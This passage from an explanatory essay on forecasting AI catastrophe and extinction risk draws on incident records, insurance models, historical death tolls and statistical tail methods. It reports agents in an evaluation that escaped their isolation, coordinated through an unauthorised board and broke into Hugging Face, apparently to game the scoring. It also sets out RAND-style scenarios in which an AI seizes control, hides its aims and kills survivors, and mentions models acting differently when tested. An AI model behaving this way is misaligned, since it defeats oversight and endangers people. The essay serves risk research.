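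The database is also a poor guide to how often incidents happen. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their collisions. Between 2019 and early 2025 they reported up to 22 a month, while the database never gained more than four incidents in a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12. When Cruise stopped driving in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero. But the number of incidents in the database rose because journalists were writing about the company, so a curve fitted to these incidents would partly reflect news coverage.

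Self-driving cars have better records. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) puts their rate of incidents with injury or damage at 5.4 per million miles in 2025. But few other AI systems have a measure of use comparable to miles driven.

Even a complete count of deaths would miss some of the most serious failures. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently in most cases to learn how the evaluation was scored. Nobody died, so a curve of AI deaths would omit the break-in. More than half of the agents took part, so their errors were far from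 independent.

A severity scale for such events could resemble the radiation scale, which measures how much radiation escaped rather than how many people it hurt. For AI, it might combine how many systems agents entered without permission and how long they kept access. The Hugging Face break-in might then rank high for the same reason Three Mile Island does. But nobody knows how often a break-in like this would lead to deaths, so researchers could not convert a curve fitted to that scale into a probability of extinction.

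### What insurers expect

Some insurers think AI's largest losses are growing. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurance companies, estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. They warn that the data are noisy and cover a short period. But over a similar period, the worst cases went from an AI-invented refund policy at Air Canada to false AI-generated claims that, according to a lawsuit against Google, cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have also sued AI companies over deaths.

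These examples are weak evidence that the tail itself is getting heavier, because the largest loss tends to grow whenever there are more losses. The number of incidents roughly doubled each year, so there were about four times as many in 2025 as in 2023. If losses had followed an unchanging power law with a survival exponent of 0.6, the largest would still have grown by a factor of about

4^(1/0.6) ≈ 10

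Insurers have to pay for larger losses whatever the reason, but a forecaster needs to know whether the distribution of accident sizes has changed or accidents have only become more frequent.

Trout and his co-authors have a stronger reason to distrust past losses. They report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents would handle tasks eight times as long after a year, and last year's losses would have come from systems people no longer use. Trout and his co-authors argue that insurers would do better to test each system directly and set prices partly by the results.

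Testing still leaves out disasters that nobody has thought of. A standard insurance model adds up the losses from a random number of events:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

N is the number of events and each Z is the size of one loss. An insurer needs a distribution for Z to use the formula, but there are no past losses from AI catastrophes to estimate it from. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and costs. The American government already does something similar for terrorism, and in 2024 it told insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta.

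Unlike a loss record, this method can include events that have never happened. Keeping the groups separate may also stop the writers from exaggerating the chances of their own scenarios. But an underwriter has no more data on an AI takeover than anyone else, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to invented probabilities would still apply.

### Forecasting from how AI systems behave

Researchers can extrapolate from AI systems themselves instead of from an industry that resembles AI. Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users send it billions a day. A harmful answer too rare to appear in testing might therefore appear many times after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, tried to predict such answers.

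They first measure how likely each test query is to produce the harmful behaviour. A query that fails once might still succeed one time in a thousand. They then look at the ten most dangerous queries and extend the trend among them. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, their formula is

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k come from the test data. For example, suppose the level that one query in 100 exceeds is a one in nine million chance of a harmful answer, and the level that one in 1,000 exceeds is a one in 3,000 chance. By the formula, one query in 100,000 would have at least a 14% chance. A developer could see the problem coming without having seen a single harmful answer.

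The researchers tested this on instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the most dangerous of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried for this test, they came that close in 72% of cases. Their method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a lognormal curve fitted to all the test queries.

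This choice between curves is much like the one Grilo and Clare disagree about. Jones and colleagues could run all 90,000 queries to find out which curve was right, but no similar experiment is possible for world wars.

However, the researchers checked their method over at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use takes six. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, but people trying to misuse a model change their approach when it refuses. A model that could tell when it was being tested might also behave differently afterwards. The researchers tested for power-seeking with multiple-choice questions, and they acknowledge that a model's answers may not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

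The forecast is also a probability of behaviour, not of deaths. To estimate deaths, a forecaster would have to know what happens after the model gives the dangerous instructions or tries to gain power. That depends on who receives the instructions, what defences exist and whether other AI systems join in. At Hugging Face, much of the danger came from hundreds of agents acting together, which testing a model one query at a time would probably not have revealed.

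## What the worst death tolls in history can show

Some people draw conclusions about AI directly from the worst disasters on record, without fitting a curve or testing a model. They reason that wars, plagues and conquests have killed enormous numbers of people but none has come close to killing everyone, so perhaps AI won't either. The strength of this argument depends on how large the worst losses were and why they stopped.

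### The largest shares of humanity

| Event | Deaths | World population | Share killed | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mongol conquests, 13th century | 20–60 million | 400 million | 5–15% | Chinese censuses that missed people who had fled |
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 75–200 million | 440 million | 17–45% | Deaths outside Europe |
| Epidemics and conquest in the Americas, 1492–1600 | 39–72 million | 500 million | 8–14% | Population in 1492 |
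| Taiping Rebellion, 1850–1864 | 20–30 million | 1.25 billion | 1.6–2.4% | Chinese records (some estimates reach 70 million) |
| First World War, 1914–1918 | 15–22 million | 1.8 billion | 0.8–1.2% | Civilian deaths from hunger and disease |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17–100 million | 1.9 billion | 1–5% | Deaths in Asia and Africa |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 60–85 million | 2.3 billion | 2.6–3.7% | Deaths in China and the Soviet Union |

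The influenza range is from ÓhÉigeartaigh, and historians commonly quote most of the others. The two world wars are fairly well documented. For the three oldest events, even the world population is a rough estimate.

The range for the Americas should probably be wider. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) combined 119 published estimates of regional populations, without judging which were better, and got a total of 60.5 million people in 1492. The table shows only the middle half of the paper's results. For Mexico alone, the estimates run from under 3 million to over 52 million. The paper then subtracted the roughly 6 million people left in 1600 to get 54.5 million deaths. But nearly everyone alive in 1492 would have died by 1600 anyway, so this number measures how far the population fell, which was partly because fewer children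 were born.

The Black Death matters most for the argument, and its global toll is very uncertain. Koch and colleagues cite a death rate of 30–50% for Europe, which had about 80 million people, so the plague killed some 24 to 40 million there. Even the lowest estimate in the table therefore implies at least 35 million deaths elsewhere, largely in places with poor records. Without those deaths, the share of the world's population killed drops below a tenth. The World's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* calls the losses in the Americas the largest in history relative to world population. That can be right only if the plague killed far fewer people outside Europe than most estimates assume.

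### The Toba eruption

The Toba volcano in Sumatra might have killed a far larger share of humanity when it erupted about 74,000 years ago, in probably the largest eruption humans have ever witnessed. Some researchers argued that it caused a volcanic winter and nearly wiped out our species, and people still cite a death toll of 97%. If that figure were right, the worst loss in history would be 97% of humanity rather than 45% at most, and past disasters would be much less reassuring.

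The newest evidence is against it. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, studied mud from Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania. A typical year there leaves a dark layer and a light one made mostly of diatoms, algae that bloom when cool, dry weather stirs the water. Just above the Toba ash is one thick light layer, followed by thinner ones. The researchers infer that the drought lasted less than two years and that the area cooled by at most 1°C, and more likely by no more than about 0.5°C. They think it unlikely that the eruption had much effect on people in Africa.

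The temperature estimate assumes that the lake responded roughly in proportion to the cooling, and temperatures at a lake near the equator don't establish how cold it got further north. But Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, found that people lived in northern India before and after the eruption, much closer to the volcano than the lake is. In 2023, *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba's last volcanic activity* still treated a population crash as possible and called the climate effects "hotly debated". A near-extinction now looks unlikely, though the question remains open.

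### Some populations lost nearly everyone

Global shares hide how deadly these disasters were in the places they reached. The share of humanity killed is the product of two numbers:

share killed = share exposed × death rate among the exposed

In the Americas, about 12% of humanity was exposed and the population fell by about 90%, which gives 11%. Paraguay had perhaps 450,000 people when its war began in 1864, or about 0.03% of humanity. If half of them died, the war killed less than 0.02% of the people then alive. (Estimates of Paraguay's losses range from under a fifth to over two thirds.)

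Koch and colleagues report population losses of up to 87% in central Mexico within 50 years and 93% in the Inca heartland by 1620. They also cite a 99% loss in the Caribbean by 1570, but that assumes a starting population of 4 million. Most estimates of that starting population are between 300,000 and 500,000, which would make the loss 93–96%.

No single disease did this. Koch and colleagues count at least eight major diseases that reached the Americas, and a new disease commonly killed about 30% of a population that had never met it. Eight such waves leave

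0.7^8 ≈ 6%

of the original population. Repeated epidemics can therefore reduce a population enormously, but finishing it off is much harder. Starting from 8 billion people, it would take 64 waves that each killed 30% before fewer than one survivor was expected. Even if each wave killed 90%, it would take ten.

Human populations can lose nine tenths of their members. The epidemics in the Americas killed a much smaller share of humanity because most people lived on other continents. If a disaster today reached everyone and killed nine tenths of them, 7.2 billion people would die and 800 million would survive.

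### What stopped past disasters

The Atlantic kept the Black Death out of the Americas. Distance also helped within the Americas, where epidemics spread in local waves and coastal Peru lost only about 10% of its people at first. Distance protects people much less today, because armies and germs travel faster and software can cross the world in seconds. A comment under Vasco Grilo's war study goes too far in suggesting that armies could not have fought on three or four continents before the 1900s, as they did in the Second World War, since Britain and France fought each other in Europe, North America and India in the 1750s.

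To kill everyone, an AI would still have to reach them physically. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND describes how his team looked for ways it could do so. Launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would not be enough, because people are too spread out and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal, but the AI would also have to find a way to kill communities that had isolated themselves.

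Distance would not protect people in another of the team's scenarios, in which an AI arranges the production of industrial greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Protection would instead depend on international monitors noticing the production.

Immunity also limited past epidemics. People who survived smallpox rarely caught it again, and later generations in the Americas acquired immunity to most European diseases in childhood. But surviving smallpox didn't protect anyone from measles. Immunity would therefore be a weak limit on an AI that could design pathogens, because it might keep releasing new ones. People can also learn to protect themselves, for example by isolating the sick or disconnecting computers, if the first attack leaves them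 time.

ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. One reason is probably that a disease that kills its hosts too quickly runs out of new ones to infect. AI also depends on people, as Steinhardt notes, because it still needs their work. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it could keep operating without people. It would also need to adopt extinction as an objective, control the necessary physical systems, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. The need for human workers is probably the strongest limit now, but better robots would weaken it.

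Wars have usually stopped when one side gave up. Germany and Japan surrendered in 1945 with most of their people still alive. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's team on the forum LessWrong, argues that this history is a reason to think AI is more dangerous. A conqueror only has to break the other side's resistance, and an AI that had done so could then cause extinction by any method, as slowly as it liked. The post is right that taking control is easier than killing everyone directly, but an AI that took control would not necessarily cause extinction.

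*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) records an argument about this among forecasters. One sceptic said that people kill cockroaches in their homes but don't hunt down every one on Earth. A more worried participant thought an early AI would see humanity as a threat and want to make sure people couldn't retaliate. Surrender might save many people from an AI with that motive, but not from one that wanted the land they lived on.

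### The argument from the worst case so far

The argument that AI is unlikely to cause extinction because nothing else has come close can be set out in three steps:

1. No disaster on record has killed more than about 45% of humanity.
2. AI is one more hazard like those on record.
3. A high probability of AI extinction therefore needs exceptional support.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument briefly, noting that "the base-rate for human extinction is zero". It credits the point to critics of longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a priority, and admits that the past is a limited guide. Vermeer's team began with a similar hypothesis, that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe out. After trying to disprove it, they concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring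 about but not impossible.

The first premise is probably true, but a future catastrophe could still be worse than any in the past. By Steinhardt's figures, the Black Death killed 27% of humanity, nearly twice the share killed by the worst plague before it. If the next fast catastrophe comes from the same process as the 17 on his list, it has a 1 in 18 chance of being worse than all of them. This calculation needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail, but we can't use it to estimate how much worse that catastrophe would be.

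Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the more worried group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. They also disagreed about whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI. The death tolls of plagues and wars can't settle that question, because none of those events involved an opponent more capable than people.

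In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) support the conclusion with a different argument. They point out that people live in many places and can adapt, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. Evidence that AI could start a disaster is not evidence that they would fail. Asking for this explanation is better than asking for "exceptional" evidence, because it makes clear what the other side has to supply. But Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate a probability, and someone could meet their demand with a good account of how an AI would overcome each obstacle.

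### What 500 years can prove

Suppose a forecaster uses only the fact that no event in the past 500 years has killed as much as a fifth of humanity. If such events have a constant chance r of happening each year, the chance of 500 years without one is (1 − r)^500. The highest rate that would still leave at least a 5% chance of such a long gap is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6% a year

This is the 95% upper bound. Over a century, it comes to

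1 − (1 − r)^100 = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

The bound means that five centuries without such a disaster can't rule out a risk as high as 45% at the usual level of confidence, not that the risk is 45%. The formula that Freitas-Groff applied to inventions gives a central estimate of 1/12, or about 8%, for the next century if each of the five centuries counts as one trial. Neither number is reassuring, and both also cover disasters that most people would survive.

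A much longer record gives a much lower upper bound on the risk of extinction itself. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used our species' 200,000 years of survival. They chose a very cautious bound of 6.9 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.7% per century. If the risk had been that high, our species would have had only a one in a million chance of surviving so long. The ordinary 95% bound would be about 0.15% per century. Leaving aside the bias that only survivors can do this calculation, the survival record limits how high the risk from old natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes could be. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a warning that even these might be more dangerous now, because modern civilisation has weaknesses that earlier humans didn't have.

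For AI, the relevant record has hardly begun. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report says that current systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control of AI. If so, that danger didn't exist in any of the past 500 years, so the formula sets no limit on it.

A forecaster has to assume something about the tail to get a much lower number from the disasters in the table. With a survival exponent of 0.6, which is typical for wars, an event at least as bad as the Black Death would have a 46% chance of killing everyone (0.27^0.6). With the exponent of 2.7 that fits Steinhardt's catastrophes since 1500, the chance would be about 3%. Few people would believe the 46% for a natural plague, mostly because they know how epidemics end. That is a good reason to expect a plague to leave survivors, but we can't use it to judge whether an AI that had taken control would leave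 any.

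## Extinction as an outcome the records cannot contain

A casualty curve extended as far as extinction gives some probability to death tolls larger than the world population, and a forecaster has to decide how to treat that probability. A second problem is that nobody would survive human extinction to record it, so a list of past disasters would contain no extinctions however likely they had been.

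### Death tolls larger than the population

No death toll can exceed the number of people alive, a limit called the extinction boundary. Suppose a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity, or 800 million of 8 billion people. A survival exponent of 0.6 implies a 25% chance that it kills at least 8 billion people, which is everyone. That 25% includes a 6% chance of more than 80 billion deaths, ten times the number of people alive.

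A forecaster can assign all of the 25% to extinction, assuming that any disaster strong enough to kill 8 billion people or more would kill everyone. Another option is to cut the curve off at 8 billion, discard the 25% and rescale the rest to total 100%. A third is to reshape the curve so that it tapers off as the toll approaches the whole population.

Cirillo and Taleb bend it. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, they transform each death toll Y before fitting anything:

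φ(Y) = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L))

L is the smallest toll Cirillo and Taleb count, H is the world population and log is the natural logarithm. The formula barely changes small tolls but stretches large ones, and it makes the death of everyone infinite. With H at 8 billion and L close to zero, 80 million deaths become 80.4 million, 4 billion become 5.5 billion and 7.2 billion become 18.4 billion. Because the stretched tolls have no upper limit, they can fit an ordinary heavy-tailed curve to them and then reverse the formula to recover real death tolls.

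Cirillo and Taleb transformed their war data because it seemed to have an infinite average death toll, which is impossible when the population is finite. They estimate that the true average for wars is at least 1.5 times the average in the data. They got a similar result for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, where the average rises from 13.9 million to 20.1 million.

But their data can't show whether the formula is right near extinction. The deadliest conflict on their list, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, killed 19% of humanity by their estimate, and the formula raises that toll by only 11%. Any other formula that left tolls of this size almost unchanged would fit the data about as well.

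The economist Robin Hanson uses one. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, sets

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

where T is the population, S is the toll that a power law would give and D is the number of people who actually die. When S is small, D is almost the same as S. When S equals the whole population, half of it dies. Hanson also assumes that humanity can recover if at least 100 people survive close together, because groups of about 70 seem to have colonised Polynesia and the Americas.

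The table applies each treatment to a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, with a survival exponent of 0.6 throughout.

| Treatment | Kills at least half | Kills at least 90% | Leaves fewer than 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile the excess onto extinction | 38% | 27% | 25% |
| Bend with Cirillo and Taleb's formula | 32% | 16% | 4.5% |
| Bend with Hanson's formula | 27% | 7% | 1 in 200,000 |
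| Cut off at the population | 17% | 2% | 1 in 400 million |

The estimates for losing half of humanity differ by little more than a factor of two, while those for extinction differ by a factor of 100 million. Steinhardt's list has only two fast events that killed more than a tenth of humanity, so we can't tell from the record which row is right.

Cutting the curve off is the hardest treatment to defend. It makes a 95% loss very unlikely only because 95% is close to the limit of 100%, but that limit is no reason to expect a disaster to stop short of 95%.

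The two bent curves treat the last survivors differently. In Cirillo and Taleb's formula, cutting the number of survivors from 800 million to 80 million takes the same extra force as cutting it from 8,000 to 800, as if each equal increase in force killed the same share of the people left, much as successive epidemics did in the Americas. In Hanson's formula, near extinction, every tenfold cut in survivors takes a disaster about ten times as strong. He chose it to represent how greatly people differ in their ability to resist a disaster, because of distance, wealth, health or military strength. He cites research on bacteria and spores under extreme shock pressures as evidence that survival can follow such a curve, which is weak support for a claim about people.

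Hanson shows how much this matters for war, using a survival exponent of 0.41. Counting every predicted toll above the world's population as extinction gives roughly a one in 1,000 chance each year of a war that destroys humanity. (His draft prints a maximum in this formula where he must mean a minimum.) His bent curve gives one in 500,000, though by his own formula the gap between the two estimates should be about three times as wide.

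### Scattered survivors, collapse and pursuit

Extinction may be less likely than a straight power law suggests, because wars end, epidemics run out of hosts and some people live in remote places. But survivors who are too scattered to reach each other can't rebuild together, and Hanson thinks it might then take many thousands of them for the species to survive.

Social collapse could make extinction more likely. Hanson points out that a modern society depends on specialised systems for electricity, water, food and transport, and a long failure in any of them can bring down the others. Cooperation may also fail. People usually keep their word partly because they expect to deal with each other again, but a judge who would normally never take a bribe might do so to stay alive. Others would then expect thieves to go unpunished, and would stop building or storing anything worth stealing.

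In Hanson's illustration, only one in fifty of the people who survive the disaster also survives the collapse that follows. If that were true, a disaster that left 5,000 people alive would end the species. Applying this assumption to the table raises the estimate given by Hanson's formula from 1 in 200,000 to about 1 in 20,000, but the choice between his formula and Cirillo and Taleb's changes the estimate far more.

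The one in fifty figure is speculative. Hanson's evidence for collapse is that deaths rise out of proportion to the force of a disaster. The survival exponent for earthquakes is about 1 when measured by energy but 0.41 when measured by deaths. He admits that social collapse may not be the reason, and a simpler explanation is that strong earthquakes are more likely to reach a city. He also draws his war curve as though it already included deaths from collapse, in which case adding them again would count them twice. But his exponent for war comes from battle deaths, which leave out most of the people who would starve.

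Humanity could recover from a collapse. A hundred survivors could not run a factory, and perhaps could not even sustain a farming society, so Hanson expects them to begin by hunting and gathering. He thinks that once they could grow as fast as early farmers did, humanity would return to its present numbers and productivity within 20,000 years.

An agent that pursued survivors would be worse than either war or collapse. Suppose an AI could find and kill everyone left once half of humanity was dead. Every catastrophe that killed at least half of humanity would then end in extinction. Under the straight power law, these make up 38% of catastrophes that kill at least a tenth. That is higher than the 25% obtained by counting only predicted tolls at or above the world's population as extinctions, because the AI would also cause extinction after disasters that would otherwise have left billions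 alive. No war or plague in the records killed off survivors worldwide in this way.

The usefulness of Hanson's main proposal, stocked refuges deep in mines, also depends on the cause of the deaths. If people differ a lot in how well they resist a disaster, some disasters will leave close to the minimum number of survivors needed for recovery, and a refuge could make the difference. On his bent curve, halving that minimum lowers the risk of extinction by about 25%. If the piled-up curve is right, refuges hardly help, because almost every disaster leaves either a large population or nobody. Hanson wants refuges to be isolated, well defended or secret so that desperate people can't loot them, but an AI that was searching for people would be much harder to keep out.

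### The anthropic shadow

Even if forecasters agreed on the shape of the curve, their records could not include human extinction. Extinction is permanent, so everyone who studies the past belongs to a species that has avoided it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes dangerous events look rarer than they are.

Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets. During a certain million years, a supervolcano erupts on half of them, and the inhabitants of each of those have a 10% chance of surviving. Afterwards, 550 planets still have people: the 500 without an eruption and 50 of the others. Only 50 of the 550, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who judged by their own histories would on average estimate the chance of an eruption at 9%, when it was really 50%. If P is the chance of an eruption and Q is the chance of surviving one, the estimate is too low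 by a factor of

(1 − P + PQ) / Q = 5.5

The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. If nobody could survive an eruption, no surviving planet would have one in its past, even if eruptions were very common.

It doesn't follow that people on one planet should raise their estimates. Suppose they think the chance of an eruption was either 50% or 10%, consider both equally likely, and then find that their planet had none. The table shows how probable their evidence is under each hypothesis and what they should conclude.

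| Evidence they use | If the chance was 50% | If the chance was 10% | Resulting probability that it was 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 0.50 | 0.90 | 36% |
| No eruption, given that they survived | 0.91 | 0.99 | 48% |
| Their survival, and no eruption given survival | 0.55 × 0.91 = 0.50 | 0.91 × 0.99 = 0.90 | 36% |

If people take their survival as given, the quiet record barely lowers their estimate of the eruption risk, to 48%. If they ignored the fact that they could only observe a record they had survived, they would get 36%, and the difference is the anthropic shadow. But survival was also more likely if eruptions were rare, and counting that as evidence too brings the estimate back to exactly 36%.

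*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument with an imagined planet where catastrophes kill nobody but sometimes turn the sky permanently from blue to green. People who see a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate predicts. They should still base their estimate of the rate on the number of past catastrophes, because once they know that number, the colour of the sky adds no information about the rate.

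Defenders of the shadow can reply that existence is different from a blue sky, because nobody can observe their own non-existence. The post answers with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random, pulls the trigger and survives. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. If survival were no evidence about which gun the player had picked, keeping it for a second round would be no better than switching. But players who always keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while players who switch have about 0.1%.

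Jonas Moss, a commenter on the post, had argued that people must take their own existence as given. Moss withdrew the objection because of the roulette example, but remained uncomfortable with "pretending we could have observed non-existence". The example seems decisive for a single planet, since anyone who ignored the evidence of survival would make a fatal choice.

The case for a shadow is stronger if the universe contains a huge number of inhabited planets. Some people would then survive whether eruptions were common or rare, so somebody's survival is no evidence either way. Even then, the argument works only if people compare themselves solely with observers at the same point in their own planet's history. The post's author sees no clear way to define that point for alien species, and rejects conclusions that depend so heavily on the choice of comparison group, a standard Nick Bostrom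 himself proposed in an earlier book. The author still calls the whole argument extremely uncertain.

Selection can also make the past look more dangerous than it was. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, gives the example of the asteroid that hit Earth about 65 million years ago. A much smaller one might have let the dinosaurs survive, and a much larger one might have killed the ancestors of humans as well. If humans could evolve only after an impact of about that size, they were bound to find one in their past even if such impacts are very rare.

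For many natural hazards, scientists can avoid this problem by using evidence that doesn't depend on human survival. Astronomers can count asteroids and watch stars explode in other galaxies. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) did this for events that would destroy the whole planet in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed relatively late. They conclude with 99.9% confidence that such events happen less than once in a billion years. There is no comparable outside record of AI catastrophes. Ćirković and colleagues apply the anthropic shadow mainly to natural hazards, and say that the distant past generally reveals little about human-made ones.

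### What humanity's age can rule out

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used our species' 200,000 years of survival to set more than one limit on the annual risk of extinction from natural causes. The less cautious limit is 1 in 87,000 a year, because at any higher risk our species would have had less than a 10% chance of surviving that long. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers this limit to 1 in 870,000 a year.

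They then tested whether selection could have misled them. Only a species that survives long enough to develop science can date its own fossils, so any species that dates them may find a long history behind it, however dangerous its world. They modelled the development of science in four ways: as a single lucky event, an event that became more likely over time, a series of events, and a process that always takes a fixed number of years.

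In the model with a single lucky event, selection hardly matters. Even if science normally took billions of years to appear, the limit would rise only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. If species typically died out after 1,000 years and science typically took a million years to appear, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually fast, and they would have existed for only about 1,000 years. Humans have existed for 200,000 years, so they probably did not face such a high risk of extinction.

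The result is very different if science always takes the same time to appear, nearly 200,000 years. Every species that could ask the question would then have survived that long, so its age would be no evidence about its extinction risk. The researchers find this model implausible. At an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million). Anyone who accepts that humanity was that lucky should also accept that science might have appeared early by luck, unless that was even less likely.

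They also cite archaeological evidence that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This is good evidence against a strict timetable, though it doesn't show that science could have appeared within the first 10,000 years.

The extinction rates of other species provide a check on the bound. Selection is less likely to distort them, since people could still study most of those species after they died out. The researchers cite estimates of up to 1.8 extinctions per million years for each mammal species, and a typical lifetime of a little under a million years for species in the human family. Both imply a risk well below 1 in 87,000 a year, so the bound looks sound whichever side is right about the shadow.

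If the survivors of a collapse needed Hanson's 20,000 years to rebuild, a natural extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year would give them about a 20% chance of dying out first, and a risk of 1 in 870,000 about a 2% chance. But those rates describe a species with many separate groups, and the risk would be much higher for a hundred people in one valley.

The bound covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over those 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall show how easily the risk from a new weapon could exceed it. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit of 1 in 14,000. Both inputs are guesses, but a record of 200,000 years without nuclear weapons can't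 be used to show that either is too high. The same limitation applies to AI, which was also absent from those years.

### Whether smaller disasters would reveal the danger

Grilo considers selection a minor problem for his study of war. He accepts that nobody would be left to analyse the data if a war had killed everyone. But a war that killed a tenth or half of humanity would have left plenty of people to record it, and his data contain no such war.

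This is a good reply as long as large wars follow the same curve as smaller ones. Suppose the share of humanity that wars kill follows a power law with a survival exponent of 0.6, and the risk of extinction is 1% a year. Wars that kill at least 1% of humanity would then be about 16 times as common as extinctions. The 199 years in Grilo's data should contain around 30 wars that killed at least 1% but left survivors, but historians know of about three. Selection can't explain the missing wars, because people would have survived to record them, so a risk as high as 1% a year is very hard to reconcile with that curve.

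The reply fails for a danger that has no smaller versions. Suppose two hazards each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. With the first, one disaster in five kills everyone and the rest kill between a tenth and half of humanity. People who survive a century of this hazard have a 55% chance of having been through at least one disaster, so finding none in their records should reassure them somewhat. With the second, every disaster kills everyone, so people who survive a century will find no disasters in their records whether or not the hazard exists.

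People facing the second hazard have only their own survival as evidence, and they had a 37% chance of surviving. By the roulette argument, having survived should make them somewhat less worried, but if the anthropic shadow is real, it should not change how worried they are. The dispute about the shadow therefore matters most for catastrophes that kill either everyone or almost no one, which is the kind Dickens expects from AI.

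Selection doesn't explain why past records lack an extinction caused by AI, however, because no AI system could have caused one. Survival could count as evidence only once such systems existed, and the evidence would accumulate slowly. If ten years then passed without an extinction, the 95% upper bound on the annual risk would still be 26%, even if survival counted fully as evidence.

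## Which AI harms could follow historical statistics

An epidemic that someone starts with AI's help would have much more in common with past epidemics than an AI takeover would have with anything on record. To decide how far historical statistics apply to a particular harm, a forecaster can ask three questions:

1. Does the harm reach people through a channel already in the records, such as infection or gunfire?
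2. Does AI change only how often events start, or also how large they grow?
3. Do the limits that stopped past events still apply?

The answers determine how much of a simple formula can come from history. The number of events a year that kill at least x people is

N(x) = λ × S(x)

where λ is the number of events that start each year and S(x) is the share of them that reach x. If AI only makes events more frequent, a forecaster can multiply λ and keep the historical curve. If AI also makes events grow larger, the curve has to change, and past events are at best a starting point. If an old limit disappears, the largest events may follow a curve that no past event belongs to. And if the channel is new, there is no historical S(x) to use.

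### Epidemics started with AI's help

A virus made with an AI's advice would still spread by infection, so records of past epidemics are relevant. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked how much AI might add to the risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 people with excellent forecasting records estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability.

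The median expert's initial estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about solving laboratory problems. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if models were also proprietary and better protected, and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory. In effect, the study treats AI as a multiplier on λ. However, the initial estimate is a judgement, because there is no undisputed epidemic of this kind to count.

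Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their forecasts imply that the risk is already about five times the baseline.
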